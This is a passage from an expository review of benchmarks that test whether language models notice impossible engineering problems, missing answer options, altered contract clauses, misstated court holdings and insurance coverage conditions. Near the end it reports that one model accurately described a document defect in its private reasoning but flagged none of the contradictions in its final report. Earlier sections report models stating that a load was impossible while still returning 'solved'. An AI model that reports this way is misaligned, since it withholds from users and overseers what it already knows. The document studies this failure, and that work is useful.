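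Training can narrow the gap between noticing that a question lacks information and declining to answer it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 reasoning model on questions with missing information. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, the model noticed the missing information in 77.8% of these questions but declined to answer only 63.6% of them. The researchers then trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. These models almost always declined once they had noticed that something was missing.

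### Whether a corrected answer is a fault or a service

An engineer who reads Fable 5.1's whole reply learns that the gauge contradicts the rest of the data, and gets the answers that would be correct if the gauge is wrong. That is more useful than "cannot solve" with no numbers. None of the statuses the model could choose was accurate either, because it had solved a different problem from the one in the question.

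But correcting a problem means choosing which fact to reject, and the model may reject a correct one. On a building site, the gauge reading is a measurement, while the position of a load may come from a drawing. If the heavier load is closer to the middle than the drawing shows, the end may really have moved down, and an answer that ignores the gauge describes the wrong beam. For the overloaded beam, the correction hides the more serious problem that a real beam would collapse before anyone could remove the load.

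A corrected answer therefore helps if the reader sees the correction and can judge it. Software that reads only the status would treat all 11 replies as ordinary solutions and pass their numbers on to the next step of a design. In six of the 11, the model mentioned the correction in a field for reasons, which software could also read. In the other five, the correction appeared only in the surrounding text, partly because the answer format required a reason only with "cannot solve".

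### A status for flawed problems

Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models with a different answer format. The new format replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a sentence naming it, but it did not tell the models to check for flaws. Yang and Wang also reran the old format over the same period. The table shows the change from the old format to the new one. A usage limit cut Sonnet 5's run short, so its results cover only 16 pairs.

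| Model | Impossible rejected | Valid solved | Both right | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 | 0 → 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 | 1 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 | 0 → 2 |

Rejections rose significantly for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. The new format probably helped the models notice flaws, as well as giving them a better label for those they had already noticed. In most of its first-round misses, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw, but with the new format it rejected every impossible problem. Asking for a type of defect may have prompted it to look for one.

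Three models solved fewer valid problems, but the evidence for this decline is weaker than the evidence for the gain. The largest decline was five problems. Even if those five were the only results that changed, chance would produce a split that uneven with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06, so no single decline is statistically significant. For three of the four models, the number of pairs with both versions right rose by far more than five.

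An explicit instruction to check the problem had a similar effect. On nine of the pairs, five Claude models rejected 18 of 45 impossible problems with the original prompt, 43 with the instruction alone and 43 with the new format alone. The notice in RoR-Bench, which told models that the problem was correct instead of warning that it might be flawed, produced much smaller gains. But when all 14 models received both the instruction and the new format, five raised more false alarms. GPT-5.5 got both versions right in seven of the nine pairs without the warning, but in only four with it.

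The retest also cast doubt on one of the first results. With the old format, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the retest. Its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from 16 problems to 3 and was no longer statistically significant. If Opus 5 had a steady 87% chance of rejecting each problem, as the earlier runs suggest, it would almost never reject as few as 12.

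The prompts and the model's listed name had not changed. Anthropic may have altered the model or the service behind that name, or the model's behaviour may vary more between runs than three runs could show. Sonnet 5.5 was much steadier, with 28, 29, 28 and 27 rejections. Nobody labelled the new replies, so it is unknown whether Opus 5 still stated the flaws in the problems it failed to reject.

### Asking only whether a design is possible

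A model might have rejected some of these problems without calculating anything, because a value looked unusual. In a random pair of one impossible and one valid problem of the same kind, the impossible one has the more extreme value at least 94% of the time. Models named the right flaw in most rejections, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain them all, but the first study could not rule it out.

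A follow-up by Yang and Wang (2026), *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, removed this clue and set each load or speed at a known distance from the limit. It used only the three-support beams and the turbine disks. Opus 5.5 and the newer GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems in the two main sets, including some only 0.01% over the limit, and did not reject any of 70 valid ones.

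Other models accepted beams loaded far beyond collapse. In the larger of the two sets, Opus 5 rejected 1 of 20 impossible beams, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 2, and Opus 4.8 rejected none, although some loads were 30% above the collapse load. Poor arithmetic does not explain this, because every model tested had a typical error of 0.014% or less when asked only for the collapse load.

Yang and Wang next gave some of the models 80 new designs, half of them impossible, and asked a yes-or-no question about each: whether the beam could carry the stated load or the disk could reach the stated speed. Opus 5 answered all 80 correctly. But when it had to give a full set of answers and one status, it accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs. In 10 of those 21 replies, it said that the load or speed was too high, and in 5 others it gave a limit below the stated value without comparing the two.

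*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in older models. GPT-4 recognized 88.1% of faulty science questions when asked whether they had a problem, but only 34.9% when simply asked to answer them. Opus 5's result is stronger evidence because Opus 5 also approved every valid design, whereas all the science questions were faulty.

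Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 impossible beams when Yang and Wang asked only for the impossible quantity, and 18 of 20 when they asked for all four quantities. They had predicted fewer rejections when they asked for more of the valid answers. The other three quantities do not depend on the excessive load, so a model might accept the beam to avoid discarding those valid answers by reporting "cannot solve".

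Unclear wording may also explain why Opus 5 rejected none of the 20 overloaded beams. The beam's two spans differ in strength, and standard theory uses the weaker span's strength at the support where they meet, but the problems did not include this rule. If the stronger span's strength applied there, 14 of the 20 beams would survive. Adding the rule, and a statement that all the data were exact, raised Opus 5's rejections only to 5 of 20. In 13 of the other 15 replies, it said that the load was impossible but still reported "solved".

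Giving each answer its own status helped Opus 5 on the original beams, where it rejected 3 of 20 with the ordinary format and 14 with separate statuses, without any false alarms. With a single status and a clearer rule, to report "cannot solve" if *any* requested quantity had no valid value, it rejected 10. On the new designs, separate statuses had no overall benefit over the clearer rule, as Opus 5 accepted 20 of the 40 impossible designs with separate statuses and 21 with the rule. The yes-or-no question worked much better, and a company's software could ask it before requesting a full calculation.

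### An option to decline

Multiple-choice tests give more evidence on how the offered answers affect rejection. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from 1,118 mathematics questions with up to ten options each. They told the models to answer "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid and warned them that a wrong choice would lose a point.

A separate analysis excluded lucky guesses, which Bedi and colleagues could not do with their altered medical questions. It covered only questions that a model had answered correctly every time with the right option present. Even on these, GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 10.2% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. Stating that there might be no valid option reduced how often Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong one from 31.2% to 9.1%. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made little difference.

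Mentioning a penalty at all can have a larger effect. Yang and Wang told models that a wrong answer would lose nine points and "cannot solve" would lose none. With this prompt, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, with no false alarms. But the same prompt led Haiku 5.5 to reject 16 of 20 valid beams.

Models that are given an option to decline can also choose it when nothing is wrong with the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) offered eight models this option on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined 0.2% of the time, the Claude models 36.1% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. Some models may have declined because they did not know the answer, which is reasonable in such a specialized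 subject, so a high rate of declining does not show that they noticed the right answer was missing.

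## Contracts that depart from standard terms or contain planted errors

When a contract leaves a point open, a court usually fills the gap with a *default term*, the term the market or the law would normally supply. The parties can agree on something else, and then the right answer depends on what they wrote. Suppose a drinks company tells its bottle maker that it will probably need an extra truckload of bottles. It would normally owe nothing until it signed an order, but a supply contract can require it to pay for bottles made in response to its forecast. A model that expects the usual rule could misjudge this contract for the same reason it misjudges an altered riddle.

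### Predicting a hidden clause

Arbel and Hoffman (*Generative Gap Filling*, 2026) measured how well readers can predict a hidden contract clause. They took real contracts, hid one clause that the parties had negotiated, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose which of four outcomes the clause required.

The first experiment used three contracts from US court records:

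- A rapper cancels a concert after an injury. The hidden clause lets the booking agency keep its commission unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation.
- An injured worker settles a claim without telling the law firm. The hidden clause entitles the firm to its full percentage fee.
- A tea company forecasts a need for extra bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets the bottle maker charge for them.

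Guessing would give 25%. The 465 members of the public averaged 55%, the 48 lawyers and judges averaged 59%, and law students fell in between. The six models, each run 20 times without tools, averaged 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 got every question right, and GLM 5.1, the weakest model, got 70%.

The human scores probably understate what a careful lawyer could do. The lawyers were volunteers recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and they read long documents for an online survey. But the 29-point gap is large, and the models worked from the same text.

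### The contract reversed or removed

A model could score well by knowing what such contracts usually contain, without reading the one it was given. Arbel and Hoffman therefore ran two controls. In one, they gave the models only the contract's title and explained that a user had forgotten to attach the document. Accuracy fell to 68%.

They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from the particular contract. The scores give the same split if one subtracts the 25% that guessing would earn:

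$$\frac{68-25}{88-25}\approx 0.68.$$

The results behind this average differed sharply between the contracts. For the law firm and the bottles, the models did no worse without the contract text. For the concert, removing the text lowered accuracy from over 90% for the leading models to barely above chance.

The concert contract contained an unusually strong hint. Another section, which stayed visible, states that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". Only 32% of the public chose the right outcome, so most people either missed that sentence or gave it too little weight. The leading models could not have guessed the answer from the type of contract, so they evidently used that one sentence in a long document.

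For the other control, the researchers redrafted each contract to favour the opposite side, with help from a model, and kept the same questions and options. Accuracy fell to 60%. What this means depends on which answer counted as right:

- If it was the original answer, 60% is the share of answers that stayed the same after the contract had turned against them. A lower score would then be better.
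- If the redrafted contracts had a new right answer, 60% is an ordinary success rate.

The article treats the fall as a sign that predictions moved with the text, which supports the first reading, but later uses 60% as an estimate of accuracy on unusual deals, which supports the second. On either reading, the models followed the redrafted text only some of the time. Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate" here.

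### The price of the unwanted bottles

The bottles contract was the hardest for the models. They chose the right outcome in 84 of 120 runs, or 70%, about the same as the public and the law students. In those 84 runs, the models then got a follow-up question about the price the bottle maker could charge.

| Price the bottle maker may charge | Runs |
|---|---|
| Market price ($8,950) or materials plus storage ($6,400), at its choice (marked right) | 0 |
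| Contract price ($8,516) or market price, at its choice | 3 |
| Contract price only | 81 |
| Materials plus storage only | 0 |

Random guessing would have produced about 21 right answers. People did far better than the models on this question.

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the prices listed in the contract's first section drew the models away from the right answer. If so, the models relied on a figure stated in the contract, while the clause that would have overridden it was hidden. That would be a different error from relying on a default term.

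The answer key is also debatable. The hidden clause allows the bottle maker to charge "then-current prices", which could mean the prices in force under the contract on that date instead of the market price. The clause doesn't specify who chooses between the two methods, either. A reader who could see the clause might still be unsure which option is correct.

The first question about the bottles has a similar weakness. The clause covers bottles made because of a forecast, and one trigger for payment is that the bottle maker has held them for more than three months. One answer option gives the forecast as the reason for payment, and another gives the long storage. Only the forecast option counted as right, although the researchers admit that the storage option is tempting. Some of the 36 runs marked wrong may have chosen the storage option.

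Lawyers did worse than the public on this contract. Most of those who got it wrong answered that the tea company had to pay only for signed orders, which is probably the industry's usual rule. Unlike most participants in the riddle experiment, the lawyers knew the usual version, and some gave the answer that fits it. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only 48 lawyers and one contract.

### Clauses that reverse the default term

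Three contracts are too few to measure how much default terms influence the models, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the experiment with 119 commercial contracts filed with the US securities regulator, nearly all in 2025 and 2026. Each of the six models made one prediction per contract. Overall, 87% of the predictions were right, and every model scored between 84% and 92%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did just as well on the 112 contracts written after their training ended, so memory of the documents cannot explain their accuracy.

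The models predicted standard documents most accurately, getting 98% right for promissory notes (written promises to repay a debt) and 95% for credit agreements. They got 76% right for employment agreements and 61% for indemnification clauses, in which one side agrees to cover the other's losses.

The researchers then had a model judge whether each hidden clause matched the default term or departed from it. The model was right on 93.6% of the clauses that matched and 59.8% of those that reversed the default. These percentages and the overall score imply that 22 of the 119 clauses reversed the default, and that the predictions divided as follows.

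| Hidden clause | Contracts | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the default term | 97 | 545 | 37 |
| Reverses the default term | 22 | 79 | 53 |

Reversed clauses appeared in 18% of the contracts but accounted for 59% of the errors. All six models missed the same five contracts, which all had reversed clauses and accounted for 30 of the 53 errors on such clauses. One was a licence that let its holder pass the rights on to anyone without asking the owner. On two of the five, all the models chose the same wrong answer. On the other 17 reversed clauses, the models were right 77% of the time, so they usually found enough evidence in the surrounding text.

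A reader who always predicted the default term would get the 97 ordinary clauses right and the 22 reversed ones wrong, for a score of 82%. The models scored only 6 points higher. Departing from the default gave them a total of 79 right answers on the reversed clauses, but also 37 wrong answers on the ordinary ones.

The gap between 93.6% and 59.8% may overstate the effect of the default. A language model decided which clauses were unusual, and the tested models would probably classify many of the same clauses as unusual, whether or not a lawyer would. Arbel and Hoffman call this evidence only suggestive.

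They also tried to remove the help that multiple-choice options give. Using 145 newly filed agreements, they asked three models to decide which side should win a dispute and to write out the missing clause. GPT-5.6 judged that the models reconstructed 53% of the clauses from a description of the dispute alone and 61% when they also had the rest of the contract. On the disputes that other models had mostly failed without the contract, adding it raised accuracy on the yes-or-no question from 26% to 49%. The contract therefore corrected many mistaken expectations, but the models still did no better than chance on these hard disputes.

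### Hidden clauses and overlooked ones

A model can read a contract correctly and still mispredict a hidden clause. If nothing else in a licence hints that its holder may pass the rights on freely, the best guess is that the holder needs permission, so the six models that missed this clause may have made the most reasonable guess from the text they saw. Nobody measured how many of the 22 reversed clauses a perfect reader could have predicted, so we can't tell how close 59.8% is to the best possible score.

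The experiment measures how far the surrounding text outweighs an expectation. Reviewing a contract is a different task because the unusual clause is visible in the text. To test whether models overlook such a clause, one would ask the same question about a minimal pair of contracts, one with the clause in its usual form and the other with it reversed. Even a model with a strong expectation might pass easily.

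Arbel and Hoffman also write that the models' 60% on unusual deals still beats every human group. The fairer comparison is on the three original contracts, where the models scored 88% and the lawyers 59%. People never saw the redrafted contracts or the 119 recent ones, and 60% is hardly different from the lawyers' score on the original three.

Models can also be tested on laws that have changed. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, describes an earlier benchmark called LawShift, which used successive versions of China's criminal code. Models often failed to apply the new provisions and relied instead on legal concepts from their training data.

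### Contracts with planted errors

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) describe a company that became liable for $14.5 million, over twenty times its fee, because its contract lacked a waiver of certain damages. To test whether models catch such faults, they planted errors in real contracts and left the altered text visible.

The CLAUSE benchmark contains over 7,500 altered contracts with about 24,000 planted errors. The errors are of five kinds: vague wording, omissions, misused terms, misplaced clauses and direct inconsistencies. Errors of each kind conflict either with another part of the contract or with US law. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the errors, following examples such as a contract that in one section requires a company to store data for five years and in another requires it to delete the data within two. In an example of a conflict with the law,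 a duty to provide "necessary accommodations" for disabled employees becomes a duty to provide them "as deemed appropriate".

Gemini 2.5 Flash filtered out weak errors. Three language-technology researchers checked a sample and accepted 98.6% of it. A lawyer confirmed that the categories were realistic but did not check the individual errors.

The models had three tasks:

- answer yes or no to whether a document contains any discrepancy
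- classify an altered contract's error as a conflict within the document or with the law
- find every error, explain it, and name the law that it breaks

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All four are now old, and three were small or inexpensive even then, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

On the first task, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked best. For vague wording that conflicts with the law, in contracts from the CUAD collection, it flagged 91.8% of the altered contracts (recall), but only 48.7% of the documents it flagged were altered (precision). Its accuracy was 48.1%.

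These three numbers determine how many unaltered contracts it flagged. Write *r* for recall, *q* for precision and *A* for accuracy. The share *s* of documents that were altered is then

$$s=\frac{1-A}{1-r\,(2-1/q)}=\frac{0.519}{1.049}\approx 0.495.$$

Of every 1,000 documents, about 495 were therefore altered and 505 were not. The model flagged 454 of the altered documents and 478 of the unaltered ones, which gives a precision of 454/932, or 48.7%, as reported. It flagged about 95% of the unaltered documents, slightly more than the 92% of altered ones it flagged. A program that always answered "yes" would have been more accurate, at 49.5%.

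The same calculation for all four models gives the following results.

| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.8% | about 95% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.5% | about 74% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.4% | about 88% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.6% | about 81% | 32.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only about 5% of the original contracts, so its score could be at most about 5% if each altered contract were paired with an original and the model had to judge both correctly. The model hardly distinguished altered contracts from originals, although the article presents its high recall as a strength.

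GPT-4o-mini's result is stranger. It was right only a third of the time, whereas a model that detected none of the changes should be right about half the time. It flagged unaltered contracts much more often than altered ones, which a failure to detect the changes cannot explain. The two sets of files must have differed in some other way, or some labels may have been reversed. Either problem would make the scores of all four models unreliable.

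The article is also unclear about whether the models received the original and altered documents together. It states that they received both, which could mean side by side. But the printed prompt contains one document and a question about whether *this* document has any discrepancy, so the models probably judged each version separately. That is much harder than comparing two drafts, as lawyers often do when the other side returns a contract.

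A "yes" about an unaltered contract can also be correct. Long commercial contracts often contain real mistakes, such as a broken cross-reference, and the question was whether there was *any* discrepancy, so a careful reader might answer "yes" for most of them. A fairer question would ask about a particular clause or obligation.

For inconsistencies with the law, Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 63.8% on CUAD to 51.9% on Roy Choudhury and colleagues' second source of contracts, mostly non-disclosure agreements. As the calculation above shows, the score fell because only about 34% of these documents were altered, and precision falls when there are fewer errors to find. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude instead that these contracts are harder, but the model flagged 96% of the altered documents and 88% of the unaltered ones, so it told them apart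 slightly better than it did on CUAD.

On the second task, most scores on CUAD were close to 50%, which is what guessing between two labels would give. On the third, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the explanations at about 4 out of 5 for clarity but no higher than 2.6 for completeness. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models being tested. The tested models named the right law less than 14% of the time. When shown one worked example, they missed fewer errors but reported more that weren't there.

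### Newer evidence on legal documents

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. *CLASH* (2026), which presents a method for finding contradictions across policy documents, cites a review of 46 studies of conflicts between regulations. In those studies, 87% of the conflicts were artificial. A model may find a planted contradiction because it is written in a different style from the rest of the contract, or miss it because no real drafter would have written it.

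Later work tries to make the errors less conspicuous. In *ContraVis* (2026), GPT-4.1 writes a contradiction for a clause with many links to the rest of the contract. One program then checks that the new text contradicts the old, and another checks that it reads naturally in its paragraph. Experts review the contradictions that pass.

Results from 2026 suggest that newer models can find contradictions but do not always report them. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) tests models on documents whose sections contradict each other and scores whether the final report flags each contradiction. One model could find the contradictions when it worked alone but missed them when it coordinated several agents. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 described a defect accurately in its private reasoning, but its report flagged none of the four contradictions as something the client had to resolve.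 Some models in the engineering tests did better, since their replies at least mentioned the flaw before reporting the problem as solved.

The answer options a model has also matter here. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had models check whether answers relied on documents that were still in force. The models received the texts and an incomplete record of which documents had replaced which. For 24 faulty answers, the record lacked the links that would have revealed the fault, so a model had to notice it from the texts.

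| Model | Faults caught for the right reason | After adding a code for conflicts | Times it used the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 2 |
| Gemini | 1 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 14 |
| Gemma | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 3 |

The code let a model report that the record conflicted with other evidence. Gemini passed 23 of the 24 faulty answers without the code but only 10 with it, reporting a conflict in the other 14. It had probably noticed many of these conflicts without the code but had no suitable way to report them. The other models' behaviour changed much less. With 24 items, a change of two or four could easily be chance, and the paper found that dropping a different dozen links from the record could turn a small loss into a large one.

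The models also caught fewer of these faults when given the incomplete record than when given only the texts. A reference presented as authoritative can therefore lead a model to ignore evidence in the documents, just as a strong expectation can.

There is less evidence about the newest models on ordinary contract review. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) asked models to review single clauses from Japanese model contracts on behalf of a client. Claude Opus 5.5 raised 47.8% of the points on checklists drawn from the official commentary. The clauses contained no planted errors, and many of the points concern a start-up's later plans, such as a sale or a stock-market listing, so the score does not measure how often the model misses errors. The paper reports that skill at spotting planted problems does not carry over to these checklists, so a high score on a test like CLAUSE would not show that a model could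 advise a client well.

### Altered court holdings

Lawyers also rely on short statements of a court's *holding*, which is what the court decided. A holding often has limits, such as making officials liable only when they act under a particular law, or only above a certain threshold. Changing the wording of a limit can make the case appear to support an argument that it doesn't, even though the case name and citation are still correct.

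Language models have made citation errors much more common. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters that involve AI fabrications or misstatements, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) tested whether models can catch such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in US federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and planted errors in half of them. For the altered holdings, a Qwen model rewrote the lawyer's statement to change its meaning, for example by altering a limiting phrase or a threshold. One original statement concerns parole commissioners who act under a law about the District of Columbia. In the altered version, they act under the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

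The other planted errors were invented citations, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers and misquotations. Each misquotation replaced only a word or two with synonyms. The change in meaning was harmless, but it was still an error because a quotation must be exact.

The models could search the web and a free database of court opinions, so they could compare the statement with the opinion it described. This makes the test fairer than CLAUSE. The table shows the share of errors that two systems found. GPT-5 ran in the researchers' own software, and Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent.

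| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Both systems found misstated holdings less often than invented cases. A model can find an invented case by looking it up, but to check a holding it has to read the opinion and compare its meaning with the stated holding. GPT-5 spent more of its steps searching inside opinions than the other models in the same software did, which may be why it found more misstated holdings.

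The figures for holdings combine small edits with other errors. About three-fifths of the misstated holdings in the dataset came from an older collection of language models' failed attempts to state a case's holding. Such a statement may describe a completely different decision, which should be easier to catch than one changed phrase. The test set appears to contain 131 misstated holdings, of which GPT-5 missed 22. If the share of edits was the same as in the full dataset, about 50 of the 131 were edits, and GPT-5 could have caught anywhere from 56% of them (if all 22 misses were edits) to all of them (if none were).

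GPT-5 had higher recall than Claude Code but also raised many more false alarms. Across all error types, GPT-5 found 84.4% of errors with a precision of 40.8%, while Claude Code found 62.8% with a precision of 76.1%. For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise 122 false alarms, and Claude Code would find about 63 and raise 20. Whether finding 21 more errors justifies about 100 extra checks depends on how harmful a missed error would be. The extra checks might be worthwhile for a lawyer about to file a brief but not for a court clerk with hundreds of filings.

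Limited access to the opinions explains part of both problems. Without search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. Even with them, it wrongly flagged 25% of the correct citations that were missing from the free database, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66%. Many free copies of opinions lack the official page numbers, which explains the poor results on wrong pages better than carelessness does.

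Some apparent false alarms turned out to be real errors. GPT-5 found more than ten slips by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs, such as "Aherns" for "Ahrens" in a case name, and Liu and colleagues corrected the answer key. Unaltered contracts in a test like CLAUSE could contain similar slips, and a model that flagged them would be marked wrong.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found the same contrast between obvious and subtle errors in a larger group of models. It tested how well 14 configurations of frontier models could judge whether a citation supports the statement attached to it. They caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

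## Insurance policies and coverage questions

Insurance policies are contracts too, but most of them decide claims through the same few kinds of clause:

- The *grant of cover* lists the losses that the insurer pays for.
- An *exclusion* removes some of those losses.
- An *exception* to an exclusion restores part of what the exclusion removed.
- A *condition* is something the policyholder must do, such as report the loss in time.

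The insurer must pay if the loss falls within the policy's grant of coverage, no exclusion applies (or an exception cancels each one that does), and the policyholder has met the conditions.

### One changed word in an exclusion

Suppose a home policy covers damage from burst pipes but excludes damage that happens after the home has been "unoccupied" for more than 30 days, unless somebody has checked it every week. The owner must report damage within 14 days of discovering it.

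The owner goes abroad on 1 January, leaves the furniture in place and asks nobody to check the house. A pipe bursts on 10 February. The owner returns on 14 February and reports the damage the next day.

The policy covers burst pipes, but its exclusion for empty houses applies because the house has stood empty for 40 days. The exception for houses that someone checks does not apply because nobody checked this one. The insurer therefore owes nothing, even though the owner reported the damage on time.

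If the exclusion said "unfurnished" instead of "unoccupied", it would not apply, because the house was full of furniture, and the insurer would have to pay. A reader used to policies that exclude unoccupied homes could miss the change, just as default terms can mislead readers of other contracts.

As with the stolen bicycle, the changed word changes the right answer only in some cases. If a neighbour had checked the house every week, for example, the insurer would have to pay under both versions.

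### Claims built from a policy's logic

*INSEva* (2025), a Chinese insurance benchmark, covers a wide range of knowledge across many business areas and task formats. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed *InsLogicBench* to also require a model to link its verdict to the facts and clauses behind it.

The researchers started with 110 Chinese insurance policies, which average about 10,000 tokens. A language model broke the clauses into simple statements, such as "the claimant was driving without a valid licence". A program chose which statements would be true, and a language model wrote a claim to match. A language model then worked out from the claim which statements were true, and the researchers kept the claim only if the result matched the program's choices.

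This produced 2,621 claims of four types. The table shows how often two of the eight tested models reached the right verdict.

| Type of claim | Right verdict | Claims | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the grant, no exclusion applies | Approve | 881 | 88% | 93% |
| Outside the grant, no exclusion applies | Deny | 682 | 71% | 64% |
| Within the grant, an exclusion applies | Deny | 556 | 82% | 71% |
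| Outside the grant, an exclusion applies | Deny | 502 | 85% | 78% |
| All claims | | 2,621 | 82% | 78% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall accuracy and Qwen2.5-72B the lowest, at 73%. A program that denied every claim would score 66%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The models did need the policies, since the three best scored only 62% or 63% without them.

Most of the errors favoured the claimant. The figures in the table imply that GPT-5.1 approved about 30% of the claims it should have denied, but denied only 7% of those it should have approved. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates are 21% and 12%. Overlooking a detail that defeats a claim would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to approve claims.

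Claims of the last type should be denied for two reasons, because they fall outside the grant and an exclusion also applies. GPT-5.1 missed the reason in 36% of the claims that were only outside the grant and in 29% of those where only an exclusion applied. If it missed each reason independently, it would miss both in about 10% of the claims with two reasons (0.36 × 0.29), but it approved 22% of them. This suggests that its mistakes cluster in certain claims or policies, although the types contain different claims and may differ in difficulty.

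One claimant had a corrected visual acuity of 0.03 in both eyes and a visual field radius of 10 degrees. The policy defined total blindness as an acuity below 0.02 or a field radius below 5 degrees, so the right answer was to deny the claim. A model approved it because the claimant could not work and depended on others for care. It judged how disabled the person was instead of applying the policy's limits.

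All eight models were between 12% and 19% less accurate on claims that involved an exception to an exclusion. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models struggle with exceptions, but these claims also required more steps. They involved 5.3 statements on average, compared with 4.0 for the others, and accuracy generally fell as the number of statements rose. Some of the drop may therefore come from the extra steps.

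The models' explanations were often incomplete, especially when there were two reasons to deny a claim. On those claims, DeepSeek-R1 gave the right verdict 85% of the time but covered only 57% of the points in the reference explanations. This is less serious than it sounds, because one valid reason is enough to deny a claim, but it would still matter to a claimant who successfully disputes the reason given and then learns of another.

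Three insurance experts checked 200 of the claims and found that the policy supported the verdict in 94.5% of them, so even a perfect reader might score only about 95%.

InsLogicBench does not contain true minimal pairs. A language model wrote each claim as a separate story, so two claims under the same policy can differ in many details. But the method could easily produce pairs. For example, changing only the acuity in the blindness claim from 0.03 to 0.01 would make the claimant meet the definition.

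### Ten life-insurance contracts

A person choosing between policies instead needs to know which ones would pay in a given situation. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne, 2026) tested models on this with ten simplified life-insurance contracts and 58 scenarios. For each scenario, a model had to label every contract "covered", "denied" or "not applicable" and quote a supporting clause.

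One scenario comes close to a minimal pair, although the contracts are for different products and differ in many other ways. The insured person dies by suicide 13 months after the policy begins. Nine of the contracts exclude suicide for the first 24 months, and one excludes it for only the first 12, so only that one covers the death. The published scores do not show how the models did on this scenario.

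Each model made 580 judgments, one for each combination of scenario and contract.

| Model | Right labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 509 | 87.8% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 423 | 72.9% |
| Gemini-3 | 378 | 65.2% |

Claude may have had an advantage, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also drafted the contracts. An insurance expert then reviewed them.

Many of the errors come from confusing the labels more than from misreading the contracts. In one scenario, a policyholder wants to borrow against a policy that has no clause about loans. The right label was "not applicable", but all three models chose "denied". The policyholder gets no loan either way, and Mridul and colleagues count both labels as a gap in cover.

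The three models made 430 errors in 1,740 judgments, 221 of them by confusing these two labels. Counting the labels as the same would leave 209 errors and raise the models' combined accuracy from 75% to 88%. The models confused "covered" with "denied" in only 53 judgments, or 3% of the total.

Another 126 errors were "covered" labels on contracts to which the scenario did not apply. One scenario asks how an outstanding loan affects a policy on two people's lives after the first dies. Only one of the ten contracts insures two people, but ChatGPT labelled nearly all of them "covered". It apparently treated any death benefit as enough. This is a real misreading, since a buyer who relied on the answer would choose the wrong product.

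At least one answer in the key is debatable. In that scenario, a drunk driver dies in a crash and the beneficiary claims an accidental death benefit. Most of the contracts do not offer this benefit, but the key marks them as "covered" because the ordinary death benefit is still payable. A model that answered "denied" or "not applicable" may have given a more exact answer than the one in the key.

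### Coverage Cat's tests of current models

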